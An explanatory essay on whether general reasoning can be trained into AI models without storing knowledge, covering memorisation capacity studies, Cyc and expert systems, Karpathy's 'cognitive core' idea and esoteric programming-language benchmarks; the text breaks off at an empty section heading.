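# Whether general reasoning can be trained without passing on knowledge

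## What the question asks

General reasoning is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including kinds the learner never met in training. Machine learning researchers disagree about whether a learner can acquire this ability without also acquiring knowledge. Some of the disagreement is substantive, and some arises because the different sides mean different things by "knowledge".

If reasoning does not depend on a large stock of facts, developers could build capable models that are much smaller and cheaper to run, and could leave out dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Otherwise, capable models will probably stay large, and leaving out a dangerous subject may make them less capable.

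### How language models learn

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The capital of Australia is", it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 60% for "Canberra", 25% for "Sydney" and much smaller probabilities for the others. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way at a basic level, according to *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

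The program contains a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training runs the network over real text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses a very large body of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes pretraining as learning knowledge about both language and the world by predicting tokens.

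The size of the error is called the loss and is measured in bits. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is log₂(1/p). The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Averaging over a text gives the loss in bits per token.

The same formula appears in information theory. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that log(1/P) is the "surprisal" of an outcome. The average surprisal of a source is its entropy, and no code can transmit samples from that source in fewer bits on average. Loss therefore also measures compression. A model can be used to compress a text into about as many bits as the model's total loss on it. If training brings the loss on some text down from 10 bits per token to 3, the weights now hold something that saves 7 bits per token. On text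 the model has never seen, the loss does not fall to zero, because some details can't be predicted from the rest of the text, such as a stranger's phone number at the bottom of a letter.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored attempts instead of on fixed text. For example, the model writes an answer to a mathematics problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. The method requires a way to check answers but doesn't require worked solutions.

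Distillation trains a smaller or newer model on the outputs of another model. It can be remarkably efficient, and Goedecke gives a reason in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* Training on ordinary text treats one token as correct at each position and every other token as equally wrong. A large model's full set of probabilities also shows which wrong answers were nearly right, so the student learns far more from each position. What the student learns this way comes from the teacher, which learned it in its own training.

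### Facts, procedures and inductive bias

Suppose a learner reads "17 × 24 = 408" among many other products. It may store the line and reproduce it on request, or it may learn to multiply, working out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and adding them to get 408. It can answer 17 × 24 correctly either way, so a tester can find out which happened by asking for a product that was not in the training data, such as 23 × 31.

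The difference between the two outcomes is large when there are many products. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and each product takes about 13 bits to write down, so the whole table takes around 105,000 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate the table would fill about 29,000 parameters. A program for long multiplication takes a few lines and works for numbers of any length.

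In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) ran much the same test on small networks. They trained the networks on between 500 and 500,000 products of numbers up to three digits long, and tested them on products held out of training. The networks reached the lower accuracy thresholds on the training products well before they reached them on new ones. With more training examples, they succeeded on new products sooner, until the gains levelled off.

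In a companion experiment, networks had to fill in the 36-entry table of scores that biologists use to align two short DNA sequences. The researchers added four random binary digits to each table, and a network could get these right only by memorising them. With few training examples, accuracy on the tables and on the random digits rose together while accuracy on new tables stayed low, as expected from rote learning. With more examples, the networks mastered the long tables before the four random digits. They had found a rule and were partly relying on it for the training examples too.

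A world fact, meaning a particular truth about a name, date, place or property, resembles those random digits. A learner who knows every other capital city still can't work out that Australia's is Canberra. Someone has to pass that fact on, and the learner has to store it or look it up. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, such as carrying in addition, and it applies to cases the learner has never seen. A product like 408 is a truth of arithmetic, not a world fact, though a learner can store it like one.

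General procedures and stored knowledge are not perfectly separate. Even long multiplication relies on the one-digit times table, which most pupils learn by heart. Language models' arithmetic also doesn't fit neatly into either category. Their accuracy rises with how often the particular numbers occur in the training text, according to *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026). That frequency should not matter if a model has simply learned to multiply, but a model that has only stored lines of text should fail on every product it has not seen.

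A learner also needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that favours some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Any finite list of products fits both the rule "multiply" and the rule "give these answers for these pairs and zero for all others", so the examples alone cannot determine which rule is learned. In a neural network, the bias comes from the network's design and the way training adjusts its weights. Networks can memorise random labels, but So and colleagues point to earlier findings that networks often learn simple shared patterns before they fit noise. Designers can also build in a procedure directly, as in a pocket calculator, which multiplies without any training.

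For the learner that does need training, something has passed from the data into it whether it stored the line or learned the method. Morris and colleagues make this exact. Take the uncertainty, or entropy, H of the training data X, and subtract the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the trained model in hand:

total information = H(X) − H(X | trained model)

Part of this total concerns the process that generated the data, and they call that part generalisation. The rest concerns this particular dataset, and they call it unintended memorisation:

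unintended memorisation = H(X | true process) − H(X | true process, trained model)

In the multiplication case, the true process includes the rules of arithmetic. Anyone who knows those rules can work out every answer and is uncertain only about which pairs of numbers the training data contained. A learner that memorized the training lines has stored a record of those pairs. One that learned to multiply does not need that record, but it still took the method from the data, and the method counts towards the total. Only a learner that could already multiply would get nothing from the line about 408, because it would have given the right answer a probability near 1 and its loss would have been near zero from the start.

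### Three readings

"Can general reasoning be trained without passing on knowledge?" can therefore mean any of these:

1. Can training impart general reasoning while passing on no information at all?
2. Can it do so when the training data contain no world facts?
3. Can the finished system reason well while holding few facts that it could produce from its own weights?

Call them the no-information, no-facts and few-stored-facts readings.

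The multiplication example seems to rule out the no-information reading, since even the most general method had to get into the learner somehow. But Finzi and colleagues raise a puzzle about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that used no records of human games. It started from the rules and a training algorithm, both short to describe, and ended up with a large network that played better than any person. Standard information theory implies that training could have added almost no information, because a deterministic process cannot meaningfully increase the information in what it starts from. Finzi and colleagues think this is clearly wrong. They also point out that "information" can mean two different things. A file of randomly generated passwords is full of information in the standard sense but contains almost nothing to learn, while the inner workings of an algorithm have a great deal of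 learnable structure. Whether AlphaZero was trained without information depends on which kind one counts, and on whether the learner's own computation can be a source of it.

The no-facts reading limits the kind of information that training may pass on, but not the amount. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) observe in *Procedural Pretraining* that models learn content and the skills for handling it from the same text, so ordinary pretraining doesn't help answer the question on this reading. They instead use what they call procedural data, the output of simple explicit algorithms, such as strings of correctly balanced brackets or random lists followed by the same lists in order. These sequences contain no facts about things like kings or cities, but training on them still puts information about nesting and sorting into the weights.

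On the few-stored-facts reading, developers may train a system on the whole web, as long as most of the facts are gone at the end. Goedecke explains the appeal with the example of a model looking for the most important email in an inbox. It has no obvious use for weights that store the order of the kings of England, and it could look such things up when it needs them. Most of a language model's parameters are thought to store knowledge, according to the forum essay *A Technique of Pure Reason*. The essay proposed a "pure-reasoner" model shortly before the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised the name "cognitive core" for a similar idea. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang (2025) found that larger models do better on both knowledge and reasoning but gain more in knowledge, which is some evidence in the same direction. None of this shows that a model could lose the facts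 and keep its reasoning, and Goedecke doubts that it could.

A yes to the no-facts reading implies a yes to the few-stored-facts reading, because a system that learned general reasoning from data with no world facts in them would finish with no stored world facts. The reverse does not follow, since a system that reasons well with few stored facts may have needed millions of them while it was learning. Showing that every learner must receive information does not show that it must receive facts about the world, and even a learner that must receive facts may not have to keep them. People often establish a no to the no-information reading and then claim a no to the other two as well.

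### Why reasoning is hard to measure

All three readings need a test of reasoning, and most of the available tests also reward recall. Goedecke notes that the original GPT-3, which probably had 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, and that a later Gemma model 58 times smaller scored about 65%. This improvement does not by itself show that small models have learned to think, because some MMLU questions mostly test recall. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one that asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance". Although the question comes from the section on logical fallacies, answering it takes hardly any logic, because a person who had never met the term could not work it out from the question.

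A question that requires reasoning at first may no longer require it once a model has seen enough similar questions. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen ten thousand. The next problem may take the first model real multi-step work, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. If the test questions themselves have leaked into the training text, the test measures memory. The same problem arises in the multiplication example, but developers of large models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders cannot easily tell which questions a model has already seen. Holding questions back from training is also a limited test of general reasoning. A network that multiplies new three-digit numbers has learned multiplication, but general reasoning requires making progress on problems of a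 different kind.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, place retrieval and reasoning on a continuum, because most tasks need both. They separate the two by how much a model has to transform information to reach an answer, from little or not at all for retrieval to a good deal for reasoning, which involves composing, calculating, comparing or tracking changing states. A science question may require recalling a fact and then applying it over several steps, and one accuracy figure for a whole exam cannot show which part the model got right. Some researchers have therefore built tests in which models can't rely on recall. *LINGOLY-TOO* disguises the languages in linguistics puzzles, and *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaces real names and dates with invented ones. Models generally score lower on the altered versions.

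## The view that general reasoning is made of knowledge

### General methods and expert systems

Many early AI researchers expected general reasoning to come from a method rather than a body of facts. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver to work on many kinds of problems. A person gave the program a starting position, a goal and a list of permitted moves. It compared its position with the goal and looked for a move that would reduce a difference between them. If something blocked that move, removing the obstacle became a smaller goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player must move a stack of discs to another peg without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc is on the wrong peg with smaller discs on top of it, so the program works on moving those first. The same procedure works on proofs in logic,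 although it contains almost no information about discs or logic.

It works less well when there are many moves to choose from. With ten possible moves at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten moves, and a general method gives little guidance about which to try. Working out the structure of a molecule is a problem of this sort, because the same atoms can fit together in millions of ways. DENDRAL, a program that Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford began in the 1960s, narrowed the search with rules taken from chemists. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, give the number of candidate structures that remained for the formula C20H43N as DENDRAL's builders added each kind of knowledge:

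| Knowledge added | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting NMR data | 1 |

First principles removed only 16% of the candidates left at that point. The rules for NMR, a measurement of how atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field, removed all but one of the remaining million. The comparison isn't quite fair, because applying the NMR rules requires NMR measurements, which added new evidence about the sample, although those measurements would have been useless without the rules.

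MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections, followed in the 1970s. It used a simple form of reasoning, working backwards from a possible conclusion through if/then rules to the observations that would support it. Engineers, geologists and banks soon had expert systems too, and Lenat and Feigenbaum saw that all of these systems had weak reasoning components and strong knowledge bases. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough to perform many useful tasks competently, because the tasks were so narrow.

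### The Knowledge Principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the Knowledge Principle from cases like these. It holds that a system shows understanding and performs a task very well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They count a field's heuristics, or rules of thumb, as knowledge, along with its facts, concepts, methods, models, metaphors and ways of representing things.

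Lenat and Feigenbaum emphasise specific knowledge because they think most knowledge loses its power when people try to generalise it across fields. They grant that a piece of knowledge is often the saved result of an earlier search, but remembering the result takes much less work than searching again. They also deny that intelligence needs a sophisticated method of reasoning that is still undiscovered. In their view, researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and reasoning is itself made of knowledge, because a strategy for choosing between these methods is just another piece of knowledge that a simple program can apply.

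John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, read a draft in 1987 and wrote back that people had always accepted the need for domain-specific knowledge, so the draft must be meant to assert something stronger. He also thought it failed to distinguish very different kinds of knowledge, such as the fact that bacteria are small organisms that reproduce and how symptoms relate to a diagnosis.

Lenat and Feigenbaum count methods as knowledge, so by their definition a network that has learned only long multiplication has acquired knowledge. If knowledge includes every method, it is no surprise that reasoning requires it, and their principle gives no reason to think that training data must contain world facts. The evidence from DENDRAL supports the more interesting claim that reasoning requires world facts, since many of the program's rules depended on how real molecules behave, but it supports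 that claim only for chemistry.

### The Breadth Hypothesis

General reasoning has to handle problems that nobody prepared for, and expert systems did this badly. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a skin disease program that is given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. A human engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit does much better because she can fall back on general electronics, then on what she knows about leaks in water pipes, and finally on switching the circuit off and on or hitting it.

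Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that intelligent performance "often requires the problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge", or to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. They called it a hypothesis because they had less evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle. Much of their evidence for it came from language. "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen" have the same grammar, and a reader can tell which kind of pen is meant only by knowing the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and animal enclosures. They guessed that writers take for granted between several hundred thousand and a few million such pieces of common knowledge.

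McCarthy's letter contains a good problem for this view. Suppose someone knows about horses and about children's birthday parties but has never connected the two, and a friend suggests bringing a horse to the party to give rides. The person has to work out whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, what to do about the frightened ones, and what the others will do while they wait. This means combining what they know about both subjects, which McCarthy thought clearly required logic or something equivalent. Lenat and Feigenbaum could reply that a method of combining facts is itself knowledge. But it would be very general knowledge, and it is what someone who wants a small reasoner hopes to keep.

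McCarthy was also unsure that new knowledge can always just be added to what a program already has. MYCIN could not represent events happening in time, and he asked whether its builders could fix this by adding rules or would have to start again. He guessed that it needed a new foundation, to which they could move the old rules more or less intact.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a deeper objection in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia", his 1991 review of an enlarged version of the paper. He complained that it went straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to engineering plans without explaining what it takes for a machine to know something. For Smith, what a stored sentence means depends on how the system uses it and on the system's place in the world, so a very large collection of sentences might not amount to much knowledge.

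### From performing to learning

The Knowledge Principle, even if true, is about how well a system performs, not about how well it can learn. Someone who has never studied chemistry can't interpret a mass spectrum, but may be able to learn how. A system that could quickly learn whatever a new problem required would be a good general reasoner, even if it started with very few facts. Concluding that general reasoning needs a large stock of knowledge therefore requires the further assumption that learning needs one too.

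Lenat and Feigenbaum add that learning is itself a task, so the Knowledge Principle applies to it too, and a learner that starts out knowing little is unlikely to learn much quickly. Their evidence is two of Lenat's earlier programs. AM applied a few hundred mathematical heuristics to about 100 simple concepts to search for new mathematics. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields. Both produced surprising results and then stalled, which Lenat blamed on how little knowledge they started with. He thought that they "probably" had enough methods. This is weak evidence, because a program with poor learning methods would also have stalled.

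The added premise is also about speed. If all learning required earlier learning, nobody could ever begin. Lenat and Feigenbaum see that babies are a problem for their view, and reply that newborn brains are far from blank, because evolution has given babies brains suited to learning simple facts about the world and eyes that pick out edges and motion. That is a fair reply, but it mostly describes inductive bias, and a learner can have a strong bias without knowing any facts about particular things.

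The view needs a further premise to show that a reasoner must store its facts rather than look them up. The best support for that premise comes from the part of the Breadth Hypothesis about analogy. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a doctor who is stuck and starts to think of the disease as an enemy, which suggests containing the infection. A doctor who knew nothing about war would have had no reason to look up military tactics. Useful knowledge often comes from a subject that seems unrelated to the problem, so a reasoner with a library may not know what to search for. This is a serious argument for storing a wide range of knowledge, although a good enough search method that looked for similar structure as well as similar subject matter would weaken it.

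### Cyc

Lenat thought the way to settle such questions was to build the system and see. In 1984 he started Cyc, a database of common knowledge written in a formal language so that a program could draw conclusions from it. According to Lenat and colleagues, no one had yet tried to build an AI system that acquired knowledge "from strength", meaning by starting with a large and broad stock of it.

The Cyc team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author had assumed readers already knew. From a sentence about using coke to turn ore into metal, for instance, they would record that coke and ore must be worth less than the metal, and then the more general rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their inputs. Cyc was supposed to help by drawing analogies. If it had a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine an enemy and had already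 matched soldiers with bacteria and weapons with drugs, it could substitute these terms and propose a medical version of the rule.

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a significant gain in performance from fewer than a million frames, or records of single concepts. They estimated that this would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. By then the system would learn faster by reading than from people typing in facts. After roughly another decade, it would reach the edge of human knowledge and continue by making its own discoveries. They didn't think a machine could reach the first of these stages by learning, so people would have to write the initial knowledge by hand.

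*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported roughly 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms after about ten years and 100 person-years of work. Lenat declared the system ready for commercial work in 2016, according to *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016). Yuxi Liu, who went through the project's archives, estimates that it eventually took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million and produced about 30 million assertions. Liu's essay, excerpted on the blog mjtsai as *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), concludes that the breakthrough in learning never came.

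Lack of size does not explain Cyc's failure very convincingly. Cyc had about ten axioms for each concept in 1995, and at that ratio a million concepts would need around ten million axioms, a third of the number it eventually had. It had also used ten times the planned labour. Comparing axiom counts is rough, since an assertion about a bank's business rules may add little to common sense. Still, a large amount of explicit knowledge was clearly not enough to start rapid learning. Cyc's failure doesn't show that the knowledge was unnecessary, because the fault could be in the formal language, the methods of inference or, as Smith would have expected, the idea that stored sentences are knowledge.

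Cyc still has defenders. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who worked with Lenat near the end of his life, calls it awesome in scope and unwieldy in implementation in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*. He thinks its biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary, and this also makes it hard for outsiders to say exactly why it fell short. By then Lenat himself wanted to join language models to a system like Cyc, whose every step of reasoning a person can inspect, as he and Marcus propose in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) says the lack of large commonsense databases has held back practical applications.

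### Content, or a way of producing it

The economist Robin Hanson took up Lenat's lesson in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one AI project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world. Much of the debate depended on what intelligence is made of. According to Issawiki's *Architecture*, Hanson used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small modular ones. He thought having a lot of good content, such as facts, routines and strategies, is what matters for a mind.

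Hanson gave several reasons, which he later summed up in *Debating Yudkowsky* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that most of the value of innovation in the wider economy comes from many small improvements, and that intelligence covers too wide a range of tasks to be a likely exception. Humans outdid chimpanzees because they could accumulate insights through culture, which doesn't require a radically better brain design. New AI architectures usually turn out to be rearrangements of old ones, and most successes had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He also cited Lenat's conclusion from Eurisko that knowing more makes learning faster. Hanson admitted that Cyc "still doesn't learn fast", and suggested that it might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

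Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had to show both that minds need content and that there is no "master trick" for learning or producing it. A system with such a trick could start with almost nothing and soon overtake one with a huge database. AlphaZero, which built up its skill by playing against itself, later became a narrow example. Yudkowsky also doubted that Cyc had much real content. As a test, he proposed replacing all the English names in a program with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he expected the test to show that Cyc understood hardly anything beyond some simple mathematics.

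Hanson answered that babies, too, get a lot of content from their genes and then receive years of teaching. But the human genome can hold only about 750 megabytes (three billion letters at two bits each), and this has to cover the rest of the body as well as the brain. That leaves plenty of room for a good inductive bias, but much less for a large store of facts.

People who have reread the debate since language models arrived disagree about who did better. Yudkowsky looks right about Cyc, since the strongest models today don't need its database and can do far more. But much of the progress came from running similar methods on more data with more computing power, so Hanson seems right about scale. Some readers dispute the second point, arguing that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a description of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, than from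 modern chips.

Pretraining looks a lot like Yudkowsky's trick, since it is a short recipe that starts from random numbers. Lenat and Feigenbaum had dismissed this route in 1987, listing "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain hopes of researchers who wanted intelligence to be elegant. They were wrong to think that people must first write the knowledge by hand, but they were closer to the truth about speed, because a network that starts from nothing needs far more text than any person could read. That text was also full of content people had already produced, which fits Hanson's view. So a learner can start with almost no facts, but the most successful ones so far have learned enormous numbers of them in training.

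### Examples and abstractions

Goedecke offers a more modern version of the view as a reason to doubt that a small model could keep its reasoning while losing most of its facts. He points out that people learn reasoning techniques from concrete examples and can apply them more widely only after a lot of practice. Those examples may be "load-bearing", so that removing all knowledge of them would also remove the technique. In a neural network, the ability to reason might consist of complicated relationships among a great many weights, including those that store trivia.

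Goedecke rightly presents this as a possibility, since some skills clearly don't depend on remembering the examples used to learn them. Most adults who can do long multiplication have forgotten every product they practised on at school, so they needed the examples to learn the method but no longer need them to use it. Other skills may be different. A lawyer who reasons by comparing a new case with old ones can't forget all the old cases and carry on as before. We would need evidence from language models to know which of these they resemble, and the answer may vary from one kind of reasoning to another.

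Goedecke also worries that a small model may not be able to reason well. He cites research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that found larger models have better abstractions. Asked about dogs, a small model activates only a pattern for "dog", while a large one also has recognisable patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on broad abstractions, and these don't fit into a small model, a small reasoner may not be possible. But abstractions aren't stored facts, so a model could need a great many parameters to represent ideas like "animal", "cause" and "exception" without storing facts such as the names of England's kings.

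## The view that a reasoning core can be separated from stored facts

### The cognitive core

Karpathy thinks a language model could reason better if it lost most of its facts. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said pretraining does two unrelated things: it fills the network with knowledge, and it makes the network intelligent. Text on the internet contains patterns of thought as well as facts, and a network that has to predict this text develops small internal algorithms that follow the patterns. One result is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. Karpathy said "you don't need or want the knowledge," but he wants to keep these algorithms, along with strategies for solving problems and ideas such as what an experiment is.

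Karpathy suspects that knowledge holds models back because they rely on it too much. Current models do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet, he says, and might do better if they remembered less. He saw this reliance while writing nanochat, a small language model project. He had written his own code to synchronize the eight chips used for training, but the coding models he tried kept recommending the standard component that most programmers use. He blamed this on their memory of how people usually write such code. He thinks people benefit from having worse memories, because this forces them to look for general patterns.

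The mistake in the nanochat story came from applying a habit in the wrong place, which is not quite the same as knowing too much. A programmer who had never heard of the standard component would have avoided it, but so would one who knew the component well and read Karpathy's code carefully. Closer attention to the code might have fixed the problem without any forgetting.

Karpathy guesses that people could eventually have a very productive conversation with a core of about a billion parameters, which would detect when it lacked an obscure fact and look it up. Patel was surprised that the estimate wasn't smaller, since models with 20 billion parameters already beat the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion. Karpathy answered that models are large because their training data are terrible. A random page from a pretraining set is more likely to be junk than a newspaper article, so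 most of what the network does with it is "memory work". He would use existing models to filter the data down to the parts that teach thinking, and he expects the core to be trained by distillation from a much better model. He would also leave in some basic knowledge, so that the model could think without having to look everything up.

Distillation limits what Karpathy's proposal could show. If the teacher model was trained on the whole web, his core would answer whether general reasoning can be trained into a model that stores few facts, but not whether it can be trained without any facts.

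Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a similar "platonic ideal" in a 2025 talk: a tiny model with superhuman reasoning, room for an enormous amount of text in its prompt, and access to every tool it might need. The forum essay that proposed a "pure-reasoner" model appeared within days of people discussing that talk. It is more open about the main obstacle, which is that nobody yet knows how to train a capable model without also training it to memorise a great deal, because every sentence of pretraining text encourages both. One suggestion from the discussion is for a large teacher model to write out the facts that a problem requires. The student model would then practise reasoning from those facts and would have less need to store them.

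### How much room facts take up

The case for a small core assumes that facts use a lot of a model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much by using short English biographies of invented people. A program wrote each biography from a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, so a model could not work these details out and had to store them. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each one contained log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, of information. The other details bring the total to just under 50 bits per person, plus a few for the name.

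Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million of these biographies and used the accuracy of each model's predictions to calculate the minimum amount of information it stored. The total levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and at about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Junk text reduced capacity more. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, which gives some support to Karpathy's complaint about the internet. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the drop to a factor of two.

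Morris and colleagues got their higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter from meaningless strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They trained networks on larger and larger sets of strings until the amount stored stopped rising. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

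Morris and colleagues counted every bit that the network saved in encoding its training strings, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also had to learn how the sentences worked and connect each detail to the right name, in a form that could later be used to answer questions. The networks trained on random strings also saw their data far more times. At 2,048 strings per step, a million steps would show a network each of 36,000 strings more than 50,000 times.

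The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on the network's design. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a version of the random-data method and reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of transformers. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 for a small transformer that memorised random links between numbers. There is no single correct constant, but these estimates all fall between about 1 and 4 bits.

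At 2 bits per parameter, a billion parameters hold 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. That would be enough to store about 40 million of the invented biographies, but it is only a seventh of the 14 billion bits that Allen-Zhu and Li give as an upper limit for the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Karpathy's core may still have plenty of room for common sense. Lenat and Feigenbaum guessed that writers take at most a few million pieces of common knowledge for granted. If there are three million and each takes 100 bits, they would fill 150 million parameters, or 15% of the core. This rough estimate suggests that a small model could store facts such as that boxes are bigger than writing pens and still have most of its capacity left for methods. It would mainly have to leave out obscure facts, which are also the easiest to look up.

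*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers evidence that facts and skills use capacity differently. Li, who works at Pine AI, collected 1,400 questions whose answers can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the year in which a little-known institution was founded. Across 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Among models of the same size, release date made no detectable difference. On general benchmarks, by contrast, one estimate is that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every three and a half months. Li concludes that developers keep finding ways to fit procedures into fewer parameters but can't do the same with facts.

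Some of the improvement on general benchmarks probably comes from practice on similar questions, but the contrast still supports the idea that skills need less capacity than facts. It also counts against Karpathy's suspicion that memory hinders reasoning, because models of a given size improved on the benchmarks without losing much knowledge.

Karpathy has better support for his claim that a limited memory forces a learner to find patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, performance on new text began to improve only once the training set contained more information than the network could store. They suggest that a network that can't memorise every example separately has to share information between examples. But large models are far past this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention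 a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text. It could store only a small fraction of that text, yet models like it can still reproduce many facts, presumably because the text repeats them often.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

If models' reasoning is tied to what they have memorised, they should do much worse when a familiar problem appears in an unfamiliar form. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, tested this by taking programming tasks that are easy in Python and asking six models to do them in two obscure languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, which work on a row of memory cells. Befunge programs are laid out on a grid and can run in any direction. The prompts explained each language's rules and gave example programs, so the models didn't have to remember the rules. The table gives the percentage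 of problems each model solved, with ten examples in the prompt for the printing tasks.

| Model | Brainfuck: print two letters | Brainfuck: sort five items | Brainfuck: copy five characters | Befunge: print two letters | Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | Befunge: factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
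| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 0 | 9 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 65 | 1 | 95 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI used a lot of reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, and Han and colleagues think this is probably why it did so much better in Brainfuck. They blame the general failure on next-token prediction, which lets a model reduce its error by learning superficial patterns instead of the algorithm behind them.

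The languages may be part of the problem, though. Brainfuck has no names for anything, so a programmer has to keep track of the pointer and the contents of every cell over a long string of symbols. Many people who can easily sort a list in Python would also fail to do it in Brainfuck, especially if they couldn't run the program.

Later experiments suggest that this matters a lot. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five newer models 80 problems in each of five obscure languages. The best models solved every problem in Python or JavaScript, but none solved more than about 11% in any of the obscure languages. In the main tests, the models solved only the easiest problems in those languages. GPT-5.4 solved two of the 80 Brainfuck problems when given only the instructions, and five when it could see the results of its program and revise it up to five times.

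The same model solved 79 of them in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). This time the models could edit files and run unlimited tests. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across four languages and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87%, while the weakest of the six models, Kimi K2.5, scored 11%.

The two strongest models often wrote Python programs, with named variables and reusable parts, to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose output was 13 times as long and passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 problems solved to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27.

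The best models can now transfer an algorithm to a language they have rarely seen, which Han and colleagues' models mostly could not do. The newer models do this largely by relying on Python, which they know extremely well. That gives some support to the view that reasoning is made of knowledge, but knowing how to program in Python is mostly procedural knowledge, which Karpathy would want to keep. The chance to experiment clearly helped as well, because even without the generators, GPT-5.4 solved far more problems than it had with prompting alone.

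### Training the reasoner first

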